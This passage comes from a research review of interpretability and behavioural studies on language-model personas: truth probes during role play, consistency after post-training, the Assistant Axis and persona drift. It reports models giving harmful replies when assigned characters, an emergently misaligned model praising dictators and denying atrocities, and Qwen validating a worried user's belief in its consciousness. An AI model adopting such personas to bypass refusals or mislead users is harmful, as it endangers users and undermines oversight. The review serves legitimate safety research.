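| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern era-believed statements. In the last row, the probe score covers only historical evil, while the behavioural results cover 13 categories, including ordinary facts. The 0.124 isn't strictly comparable either, because the paper first gives it as a rise in score but later as the difference between era-believed and era-false statements at an earlier layer.

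Fine-tuning changed how the model spoke much more than it changed what the model represented as true. The fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements that their characters would have believed, over four times the rate for the false ones. Good imitation could explain the low rate for false statements, since the prompt for Darwin describes him as modest, and a modest man might give way when told that experts disagree. But the real Darwin presumably wouldn't have defended his true beliefs so much more often, because he couldn't have known which of his beliefs would later prove true. The model's modern knowledge seems to have affected how it played the part, which supports the idea of a shared stock of knowledge but also makes the model a worse imitator.

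### The protection gap

Playing a character did affect the probe's scores in one consistent way. Sturgeon and colleagues measured it with what they call the protection gap:

gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score)

In a late layer of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 after fine-tuning, 0.46 with 32 in-context examples and 0.56 after character training. The gap was positive for all 15 characters under the first three methods and for 14 after character training.

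The gap of 0.93 is in the probe's raw units, not on the scale from false to true, so it doesn't show that the model had come to believe nearly everything its character did. A gap can also be positive without any falsehood moving towards the truth. In an earlier layer, the system prompt lowered the average era-believed score by 0.91 and the average era-false score by 1.88, which gives a gap of 0.97. It lowered the scores of simple, timeless truths by 2.38. Every average fell when the model was in character, and the average for the character's own errors fell least. This is compatible with shallow role play, in which the network encodes what Darwin would accept but still represents it as false.

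On the probe's scale from false to true, false statements that people of the era believed averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, while true statements from the same period averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the average for the false statements by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before the model was trained to play anyone. The probe apparently scores old scientific errors as partly true because they sound plausible.

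Part of the gap depended little on the particular character. When the researchers gave Llama biographical facts about the other characters instead of the matching one, the gap in that earlier layer fell only from 0.88 to 0.67. Neutral facts from an encyclopedia still produced a gap of 0.33. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biographies produced a gap.

### Training that changes more than the voice

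Character training seems to have changed Llama more deeply than fine-tuning did. Llama became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths, and its probe scores fell for truths that the character's period rejected. However, this fall appeared only when Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on the altered model. The original probe didn't detect it, and measured a gap of just 0.04 between era-believed and era-false statements, compared with 0.201 for the retrained probe.

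Character training had changed the direction in the network's activations that best separates true statements from false ones. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A retrained probe can follow such a change, but it might also pick up something else, such as a historical subject. The researchers tested for this by removing the direction that distinguished era-believed from era-false statements, and 61% of the gap remained. So character training probably did change how Llama represents truth, though by less than the retrained probe alone suggests.

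Emergent misalignment had a broader effect. Probe scores rose by 0.29 for denials of atrocities, 0.27 for praise of those responsible and 0.16 for conspiracy theories, but by only 0.01 for false statements about everyday facts. Retraining the probe can't explain the increase, because the increase was larger with the original probe (0.48 for denials). Some of the statements are value judgements, such as one that calls Hitler a visionary leader, and their higher scores may reflect approval. The denials are factual claims, so their increase is harder to explain this way.

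The behavioural results are less specific. The misaligned model also defended false statements about everyday facts at high rates, although the probe scores for those statements had barely changed. It defended only 35% of true statements, so it wasn't defending every statement indiscriminately.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a character's replies points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. If they are right, the characters may share a stock of knowledge that training can corrupt for all of them. But the misaligned Assistant may be just another character, and others may still have access to an accurate account of history. Researchers could test this by having the misaligned model play an honest historian and checking whether its probe scores return to normal.

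### A conversation that reversed the probe

In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, Lampinen and colleagues found that their truth probe reversed along with the model's answers after the chakra script, scoring the false answers as truer than the true ones. The same happened after a published conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. That conversation reduced Gemma's accuracy from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The correct answer to that example was taken to be "no". The probe remained accurate on general science questions in both cases.

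The stable science scores are weak evidence of a shared stock of knowledge. A mystic agrees with everyone else that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so a network with a separate set of facts for each speaker would also give stable scores. The real test is the questions on which speakers disagree, and the results on those reversed.

In another script, two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's scores swung as the model took each side in turn. By the later turns, the context contained claims from both sides, so the model can't simply have been accepting everything it had read.

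Stories in Gemma's context changed its scores much less than conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed them, and a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. It seems to matter whether the text presents the claims as the model's own statements or as fiction.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changed. The changes were easy to reverse, which supports their interpretation. When they added an exchange to the chakra script in which the chatbot criticises its earlier replies, the scores moved much of the way back. But if that interpretation is right, the probe measured what the current speaker takes to be true, so it can't show that a shared stock of knowledge lies beneath the different voices.

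Reversal was also clearer in larger models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed it too, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. We would expect this if models that are better at imitation take on a speaker's outlook more completely, although the smallest model may just have been worse at following a long conversation.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues found that Llama could play Darwin with little change in its representation of truth, while Gemma's representation reversed after one conversation. The topics may explain part of the difference. A model's training data will include a great deal about why the aether theory failed, whereas Gemma's weaker knowledge of chakras should have been easier to override.

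The contexts also differed greatly. A system prompt gives Darwin's period and manner but doesn't have him say anything about the aether, whereas the chakra script has the chatbot assert the relevant claims at length. Schouten and colleagues found that a chatbot version of the open model OLMo was more likely than its base version to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflicted with its own assessment. A script full of the chatbot's own claims may have a similar effect if nothing marks them as fiction.

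The two teams also read the activations in different places. Sturgeon's team put each statement in the user's message and read the activations at its last word, while Lampinen's team read them at the "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply. Sturgeon's team report that their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's turn. This is evidence against an otherwise promising explanation for the teams' different results, which is that a model playing Darwin can consider a user's claim without endorsing it, whereas an answer in its own turn commits the character to a position.

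The probes also differed. Sturgeon's was trained on plain statements outside any chat. When the researchers put similar statements into Llama's chat format, the probe did no better than chance in layers 24 to 30. In layer 56, it scored a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time. They therefore used layer 56 for their main comparisons, but several other results, including the 0.124, come from layer 30.

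In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They had the models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They criticise the earlier work on historical characters for using statements that the model might never have made itself, so they collected false answers that the models gave in character. They placed each false answer, and the true answer that the ordinary Assistant had given, after the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed just by recognising the prompt.

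In Llama, a probe trained on plain statements, much like Sturgeon's, scored the true answer above the false one only 60.7% of the time. A new probe did so 97.6% of the time. Its training included questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer, so it couldn't succeed by detecting whether an answer followed the prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe scored at least 90%. Both models therefore still contain information that separates true answers from false ones when a prompt has them play a character.

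The weak result for the plain-statement probe raises a doubt about Sturgeon's findings. If such a probe barely detects truth while the model is in character, a small change in its score doesn't show that the representation stayed the same. The doubt isn't decisive, because von Klinski's team usually read activations from around the middle of the network, where Sturgeon's probe also failed. The behavioural results don't depend on a probe.

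Lampinen's probe was also trained on reversed answers, in the opposite-day examples, yet it reversed where the new probe did not. Training on reversed answers therefore can't explain the difference by itself. The remaining possible explanations are the topic, where the researchers read the activations, and the long conversation. Von Klinski's team didn't test a long conversation, and a good next step would be to apply their probe to Gemma after the chakra script.

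### What a truth probe measures

A simple model shows how probes could give opposite results even on the same network. Suppose that a probe's score for a statement is

score = a × T + b × S

where T is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and S is 1 if the current speaker believes it and −1 otherwise. In ordinary training examples, the speaker believes what is true, so T and S are always equal. A probe with a = 3 and b = 1 then gives the same scores as one with a = 1 and b = 3, namely 4 for truths and −4 for falsehoods.

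When the speaker is a mystic who denies a true statement, the first probe gives 3 − 1 = 2 and still classifies the statement as true. The second gives 1 − 3 = −2, so it has reversed, as Lampinen's probe did. Even the first probe would show a protection gap. When the model starts to play Darwin, S changes from −1 to 1 for the aether but stays at −1 for falsehoods that Darwin would reject, so the gap is 2b, or 2 points.

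Opposite-day examples don't fully solve this problem. Someone who gives wrong answers as a game still knows the right ones, so T and S remain equal. The examples can train a probe to ignore what the speaker says, but not what the speaker believes. Von Klinski's training examples have the same limitation, yet the probe trained on them also passed a test of private belief, in which the system prompt described characters such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13. That probe always scored the correct answer higher, while the plain-statement probe did so only 62.1% of the time.

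Probes can also track features unrelated to anyone's beliefs. In another test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)" with "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6. The plain-statement probe ranked the correct answer higher only 7% of the time, so it was mostly detecting which answer followed the instruction. Most of the other seven existing probes also did worse than chance.

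Critics had raised this kind of problem earlier. According to Schouten and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on true and false sentences could fail on negated ones, and warned that a probe might detect whether a belief is common instead of whether it is true. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) makes the related point that probes trained on only one or a few datasets may learn accidental features of those datasets.

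Irrelevant context can also change the scores. In tests on Llama 2 7B, Schouten and colleagues found that an unrelated sentence, or even a string of random characters, often changed a probe's score about as much as relevant information did. Training the probe on examples with context roughly halved this effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that relevant context usually changes the representation of truth more than random context does. The longer prompt could therefore partly explain why scores generally fell when Llama played a character.

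The best reply is that probe scores predict what models do. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models defended about 7% of claims people of the era believed when the claims' scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% when they were one standard deviation above. The link remained when the researchers used the change in each score caused by training, which suggests it doesn't arise only because plausible claims both score higher and are easier to defend. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the network's representation of a premise towards "false", the probe's score for a conclusion that followed from it dropped by up to about ten percentage points, so the network evidently uses something close to what the probe measures.

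A probe that predicts a model's behaviour still hasn't necessarily found knowledge that the model has but doesn't express in its answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that probes often did better than a model's own answers largely because the probes' confidence was better calibrated. It also found that fine-tuning a small model to answer questions worked better overall than probing it, although the probe was slightly more accurate on one test.

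Even the new probe does not show whose knowledge it detects. Von Klinski and colleagues defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default Assistant would say, and they discarded every question that the Assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the truth and the Assistant's opinion are the same. When the model speaks as a flat-earther, its network may contain a neutral record of the facts, or it may still represent what the Assistant would have said. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need questions that the model reliably gets wrong as the Assistant but can answer correctly as another speaker, such as a specialist.

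## Base models and post-trained models compared

If post-training leads a model to imitate one speaker, the post-trained model should contradict itself less than its base model. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so researchers can compare them. The results so far conflict. Post-trained models looked more consistent in two comparisons and less consistent in a third, while a fourth suggests that post-training mainly makes a model repeat itself. Much of the conflict seems to come from the comparisons defining consistency differently.

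### Why the comparison is hard

A base model may continue a bare question with more questions, so researchers usually prompt it differently from a chatbot. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave their base models three worked examples before each question and gave the chatbots none. The examples show a base model what kind of answer to write, but they also give it cues about who is writing. A difference in the answers could therefore come from the prompts rather than post-training.

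The other difficulty is that a model can give the same answer again and again without having a stable belief. Suppose that a base model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time when the prompt reads like a newspaper column and 40% of the time when it reads like a forum post. Post-training then makes the model more decisive, without changing which answer it favours in either setting, by raising the odds of "yes" to the tenth power:

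new odds = (old odds)¹⁰

In the newspaper setting, odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1, so the 60% becomes 98%. By the same rule, the 40% in the forum setting becomes 2%.

| How often two runs disagree | Base model | More decisive model |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs in the same setting | 48% | 3% |
| One run in each setting | 52% | 97% |

The model now contradicts itself across the two contexts nearly every time, even though disagreement between repeated answers to one prompt falls from 48% to 3%. A researcher who only repeated that prompt might conclude that the model had settled on an answer. If "yes" had been the more likely answer in both contexts, at 60% and 70%, the same change would have reduced disagreement between them from 46% to 2%. Greater decisiveness therefore makes contradictions between contexts rare when the same answer is more likely in both, and almost certain when different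 answers are.

Indecisive answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model gives each of two answers a 50% probability in every context, a measure that compares probabilities will rate it as perfectly consistent, although two runs will disagree half the time.

### Answers that vary less

Jang and colleagues tested decisiveness directly by asking models to choose at random. A prompt might ask for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, for example. They ran each prompt 200 times and measured the distance between the requested shares, pᵢ, and the shares that the model produced, qᵢ:

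distance = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always picks A in this example scores 0.3.

Across five tasks of this kind, the base models had an average distance of about 0.2. The average for their post-trained versions was higher by 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 in Mistral 7B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and all three did badly on the two tasks with five unequal options.

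OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, got worse at every stage:

| OLMo-2 7B | Average distance from the requested shares |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on demonstrations | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

Not every kind of further training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, but not to follow instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model.

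Jang and colleagues also dealt with the problem of unequal prompts. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its post-trained version, then added back different amounts of the difference:

weights = base + α × (post-trained − base)

α runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the post-trained one. With the same three worked examples in every prompt, Qwen2.5's distance rose steadily from 0.198 to 0.459 as α increased. Earlier, with different prompts for the two versions, it had risen from 0.203 to 0.540. The difference in prompts therefore accounts for less than a quarter of Qwen2.5's original gap, and for almost none of the gap from the first stage of OLMo-2's post-training.

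The narrowing shows up in opinions as well. GPT-4o answered survey questions as various simulated Americans, each with a stated age, sex, race, education, income and party. Of 100 pairings of a person with a question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 runs. But when GPT-4o was asked what percentage of the public would choose each option, its estimates were about twice as close to the real survey results as the simulated people's pooled answers were (a distance of 0.22 against 0.46). The network evidently retained information about the variety of people's opinions that its answers in character didn't show.

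Those fixed answers also depended on the layout of the prompt. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the options, rephrased the questions and moved the description of the person to a different part of the prompt, the spread of answers from the same simulated person rose from 9% of the maximum to about 35%. Changes to spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt had almost no effect. A person who holds an opinion shouldn't change it because the options are in a different order. But as in the invented example, a model can be nearly certain of its answer under each layout and still give different answers under different layouts.

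Some of the repetition is habit and doesn't reflect a belief. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in about half of the runs.

### Base models that looked more consistent

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about post-training. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, including controversial ones such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving, for a total of about 8,000 questions with paraphrases and translations. They then measured how much a model's probabilities for "supports" and "opposes" changed between paraphrases of one question, and between different questions on one topic. A score of 0 means the probabilities never changed, and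 the highest possible score with two options is about 0.46.

The base models generally answered more consistently than the post-trained ones. On American topics in English, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's average inconsistency score across the questions on a topic rose from 0.12 before post-training to 0.19 after it. The one exception was that the post-trained Llama 3 was more consistent than its base version across paraphrases.

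The averages don't show how much more the post-trained model's scores varied by topic. The base model's scores all lay between 0.07 and 0.20, while the post-trained model's ranged from 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia. Greater decisiveness would produce this pattern. If the questions on a topic all lean the same way, a decisive model gives the same answer to each and scores close to 0. If they lean different ways, it switches sides and scores near the maximum. A less decisive model's answers shift a little in both cases.

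The base model may have scored well mainly because it never gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. Moore and colleagues didn't test this, but they could use the probabilities they already have to count how often the more probable answer changes from one question to the next. If it changes as often in the base model as in the post-trained one, the base model's advantage is an artefact of the measure.

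The same problem affects the comparison with people. The 84 participants who answered several questions on a topic had an average score of 0.29, worse than either version of Llama 3. But participants had to choose one option, which the measure treats as a probability of 0 or 1, while the models could split probability between options. Some of the apparent human inconsistency must come from this difference.

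A high score across a topic also needn't involve a contradiction. Someone can consistently think that euthanasia is morally acceptable and that it should be illegal. Paraphrases are a cleaner test, and the base models did better on them in every pair except the larger Llama 3. That result is compatible with the mixture-of-speakers account, because a neutral paraphrase contains little new evidence about who is writing, so a good imitator should give it the same mixture of answers as the original question.

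Moore and colleagues also found that post-trained models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Across questions on the same topic, the larger Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Post-training may have given these models definite positions on topics where most writers and most raters agree, and left them to answer each question separately on other topics.

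### Beliefs alongside other beliefs

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) looked for consistency inside the network. It draws on philosophers who hold that a real belief should survive alongside everything else a person considers possible. If a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is the more fragile of the two.

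They first used a probe to sort statements into those that a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgement. To train the probe on the last group, they included statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. Next, they took each believed statement P and paired it with every other statement x that the model didn't disbelieve. A second probe read the network's activations on the sentence "Given x, P" and estimated how strongly the model still supported P. The graded belief stability of P is

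γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

The threshold t is the lowest support that the first probe measured for any statement it classed as believed. If there are 200 other statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, and P's support stays above t alongside 176 of them, then γ(P) is 0.88. Typical values for post-trained models were 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

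Dies and colleagues calculated these scores in all three subjects for 12 base models and their post-trained versions, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Within each pair, they compared only statements that both versions believed. Stability was higher after post-training in 28 of the 36 comparisons. Tossing a fair coin 36 times would give at least 28 heads less than once in 1,000 attempts, but the comparisons aren't independent, since each pair of models appears three times and there are only four model families. The size of the difference varied widely, and sometimes the base model was more stable. On city locations, for instance, the smallest Llama was substantially more stable before post-training.

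The higher scores are hard to interpret. Some of the gain could come from differences in measurement, because the probes, the threshold and the set of statements that the model doesn't disbelieve all differ between a base model and its post-trained version. Dies and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute values, because another way of estimating the same conditional support pushed nearly all the scores towards 1.

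Most of the pairings must also be between unrelated facts, such as the locations of two distant cities. Schouten and colleagues found that an unrelated sentence can shift a truth probe's score about as much as a relevant one. A higher stability score may therefore mean only that extra text disturbs the network less. That would be useful, but it isn't the same as having beliefs that support one another.

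The best evidence that the measure captures something real is that it partly predicts behaviour. Dies and colleagues matched pairs of statements that a model believed equally strongly but with different stability, then had a user challenge the model's answer three times. Among post-trained models, confidence in the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 cases, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. Among base models, the differences were smaller and clustered around zero. The base models received the conversation as a plain transcript, so a task that suits chatbots may have been a poor test of them. Still, the score's link to behaviour is weakest in base models, which post-training is supposed to improve on.

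### Resistance to false statements

None of these measures directly counts how often a model drops a correct answer it would otherwise give. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) came closer in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They wrote false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, based on 3,462 facts, and expressed each claim in 19 ways. These included stating it outright, attributing it to an authority or a brother, hedging it, joking about it and phrasing it for a small child. They tested base and post-trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

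After each false claim, the model answered two separate questions: whether London is the capital of France, and whether Paris is. It followed the claim if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and kept to its own knowledge if it said the reverse. The context-following rate is

rate = followed the claim / (followed the claim + kept to its knowledge)

Du and colleagues counted a fact only if the model had answered both questions correctly when the false claim was absent. Every case in which the model followed the false claim is therefore an across-context contradiction.

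By this measure, the base models generally contradicted themselves at least as much as their post-trained versions. The gap was particularly large for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llamas and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, especially when the false claim included "definitely" or "might". The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose post-trained version followed the false claims 18.1% more than its base version. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less than the smaller ones did.

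Post-training seems to have made most of these models better at sticking to what they know. Imitation of the claim's writer would also explain why base models go along with the claim. The early attention heads that promote a stated answer were already present in the base version of Llama, so post-training may change how much weight the rest of the network gives to their output. Du and colleagues suggest instead that post-training teaches models to attend more closely to instructions in the prompt. I think this predicts the wrong result, because a model that paid closer attention to "Remember that London is the capital of France" should obey it more.

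Two features of the design make the base and post-trained models harder to compare. Each model was tested only on facts it knew, so a base model and its post-trained version didn't get quite the same questions. If post-training helped a model answer more questions, its test would include more facts that it barely knew, which are presumably easier to override. The rate also leaves out cases in which a model answered yes to both cities or no to both, although those answers contradict each other too. A count of these cases for each version would be useful.

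### Different characters with similar answers

Another way to look for a single speaker is to have a chatbot play many characters and see whether the characters differ. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight post-trained models play 1,144 fictional people, each with a profile of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies. In character, the models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 real Americans.

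To see how much of the human range a model reproduced, they drew a neighbourhood around each real person's answers and counted the share of neighbourhoods that contained at least one character. This share ran from 6% to 80%. They also calculated how many of the five options a population effectively used:

E = 1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of people who choose each option. E is 5 if people use all the options equally and 1 if everyone picks the same one. Real people averaged 3.69 and seven of the eight models used fewer, down to 1.36 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for role play. In that model, 84% of all the answers were the middle option.

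Moral judgements barely depended on a character's politics, which accounted for at most 0.5% of the variation in any model. In Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 characters gave the same answer to 17 of the scenarios. Without human answers to the moral scenarios, we can't tell how much politics should have mattered, so these results don't show that a single speaker was answering for every character.

On personality, the models often made the opposite mistake and exaggerated traits that a profile assigned explicitly. In the models that followed the profiles most faithfully, the gap between characters high and low in a trait was at least three times what psychologists would call huge. The characters clustered into caricatures, which is hard to explain if a single personality was showing through.

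Training for role play narrowed the population further. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on literary characters to produce CoSER-Llama-8B reduced the share of human neighbourhoods it reached from 47% to 16%. Similar training reduced Qwen3-32B's share from 64% to 56%. But CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the options than any other model on the moral scenarios, so a narrow range in one task doesn't imply a narrow range in another.

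Another role-play model, MiniMax-M2-Her, wrote the most complex self-introductions but did not portray each character consistently. Differences between repeated attempts at the same character accounted for 83% of the variation in the introductions' language, so its characters differed from run to run almost as much as they differed from one another.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test base models, because a base model that can't follow the instruction to play a character would fail for that reason alone. Their results show that further training on characters didn't fix the similarity between them, but can't show that ordinary post-training caused it.

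### Which kind of "one speaker" the results support

"One speaker" can mean a consistent style, a set of beliefs that fit together in ordinary conversation, or beliefs that hold in every context. The narrowing that Jang and colleagues measured is evidence of little more than a consistent style, because a model can nearly always give the same reply to the same prompt and still change its answer when the prompt's layout changes. The similarity between characters in *The Chameleon's Limit* is also evidence of little more than a consistent style.

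The stability scores and the post-trained Llama 3's nearly constant answers on topics such as women's rights are modest evidence for the second meaning, though the model's answers on euthanasia count against it. Only the false-claims experiment bears on the third meaning, since each claim changes the context of a fact the model otherwise gets right. Post-training usually made models follow false claims less often, but the post-trained Qwen3 models of every size still followed most kinds at a high rate. A model that gives the right capital city despite false claims may also be less consistent on questions about which people disagree.

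A fair test would give the base and post-trained versions of a model the same questions, cues and paraphrases, using only questions that both answer correctly in a neutral prompt. It would also need to give both versions each prompt as plain text and as a chat. Using plain text alone would make the prompts identical but put the post-trained version at a disadvantage, because without the chat format it may not be writing as the Assistant at all. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, treated a request for a poem as part of a programmer's notebook.

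The test should also equalise decisiveness. Researchers could rescale each model's odds until both versions varied equally from run to run in the same context, before comparing contexts. In the invented example, taking the tenth root of the post-trained model's odds gives back the base model exactly, so the comparison would correctly show no other change. A simpler check is to count how often the favoured answer switches between contexts, which doesn't depend on decisiveness. Researchers could repeat this count while using Jang and colleagues' method to add post-training a little at a time. If the favoured answer switched less and less often as α rose from 0 to 1, that would be good evidence that post-training had unified the model's beliefs as well as narrowed its output.

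## How other speakers return after post-training

Post-training does not remove every speaker except the Assistant, since others come back when a prompt asks for one, during some long conversations, and after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. The last case is the hardest to interpret, because training can add a new speaker as well as bring back an old one.

### Characters that a prompt asks for

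Requested role play doesn't by itself refute the idea of one speaker. When a model plays a pirate for an hour, the only speaker could still be the Assistant, as long as the Assistant is the one playing the pirate throughout.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It still answered as the Assistant, saying that Alibaba had developed it. When they shifted the network's activations away from those typical of the Assistant, the same model claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

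Models also behave differently when asked to play a character. The three models that Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful replies to 0.5–4.5% of harmful questions asked on their own, but to 65–89% when the prompt assigned a character likely to comply. This suggests that refusing is a habit of the Assistant character more than of the network as a whole. But an Assistant that followed instructions too readily could produce the same figures.

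### How the Assistant Axis is extracted

To measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant, Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive mind. They used five prompts for each role and asked 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. They discarded replies that didn't fit the role, then averaged the network's activations over the rest to get a list of numbers, or vector, for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

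axis = (average for the default Assistant) − (average over the role vectors)

The projection of a new reply's activations onto this axis shows how Assistant-like the reply is.

The researchers also found the main direction along which the roles differed, leaving out the default Assistant. It ran from bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, and closely matched the axis. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, but was well inside the range of the other roles on the next nine directions. The network therefore seems to represent the Assistant as one character among many, though an extreme one on the main direction.

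Something like the axis exists before post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the chatbot's replies in its various roles, the main directions of variation were nearly identical to the chatbot's. This shows only that the base model can distinguish these roles in text the chatbot wrote. In a better test, researchers added the chatbot's axis to the activations of two base models while they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described therapists and consultants more often, and a religious purpose less often. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that the Assistant is partly made of human characters.

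### Conversations that pull a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues then had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

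Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift", but the movement may be less gradual than the name suggests. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Much of the drift could therefore be the model responding to each new message as the user becomes more emotional or insistent. The mixture-of-speakers account would predict this, although the user's messages also depend on what the model has already said.

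In one conversation, Qwen first told a user that it wasn't aware in the way a person is. The user kept insisting that it was, and mentioned that their family was worried about them. By then Qwen was far from the Assistant end of the axis, and it told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". Gemma's reversed answers after a script about chatbot consciousness may have the same cause, but that experiment didn't measure Gemma's position on the axis.

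A model's position on the axis doesn't show which character has replaced the Assistant. A model playing an angel is about as far from the Assistant as a model playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Across all roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52).

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection:

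h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activations at one layer, v is the axis and τ is the minimum. If the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise it leaves h unchanged. With τ near the Assistant's typical value, capping reduced harmful replies from assigned characters by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence didn't fall. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen's replies stayed cautious.

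The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many settings and chose the best one using the same tests that produced the figure. Over 40% of the harmful replies remained, so keeping a model near the Assistant on this one axis evidently doesn't guarantee that it will behave as the Assistant.

### Assigned characters that fade

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that models drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were made up of ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten different points and asked the model the same test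 questions at each one.

As the dialogues went on, the models answered less like their assigned characters and more like the default Assistant. Their personality scores moved away from the characters' scores and closer to those of the same models with no character assigned. By the end, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from the default ones. Phrases typical of the default, such as "As an AI", became more common, and the models refused more unsafe requests. Larger models kept their characters better, but even the largest partly lost them.

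The two studies' results are compatible. The models started as the Assistant in one study and as another character in the other, and practical requests favoured the Assistant in both. Characters faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they asked about the character's life. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a series of how-to questions brought Qwen back from the role of a corrupt information broker, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

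Cues in the latest message can't fully explain why the characters faded, since this also happened in interviews that kept asking about them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as the dialogue grows, the description at the start of the prompt has less influence. If so, these models return to the Assistant when cues for other speakers weaken. Post-training has made the Assistant strongly favored, but other speakers remain possible.

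The kind of conversation could also determine whether a model answered. After 102 rounds of playing Lestat, Gemma 3 27B explained what crack cocaine is when the earlier rounds had been ordinary requests. When they had been an interview, it refused and described itself as a safe and helpful AI assistant.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can bring out other behaviour that no prompt requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the Assistant supplied insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

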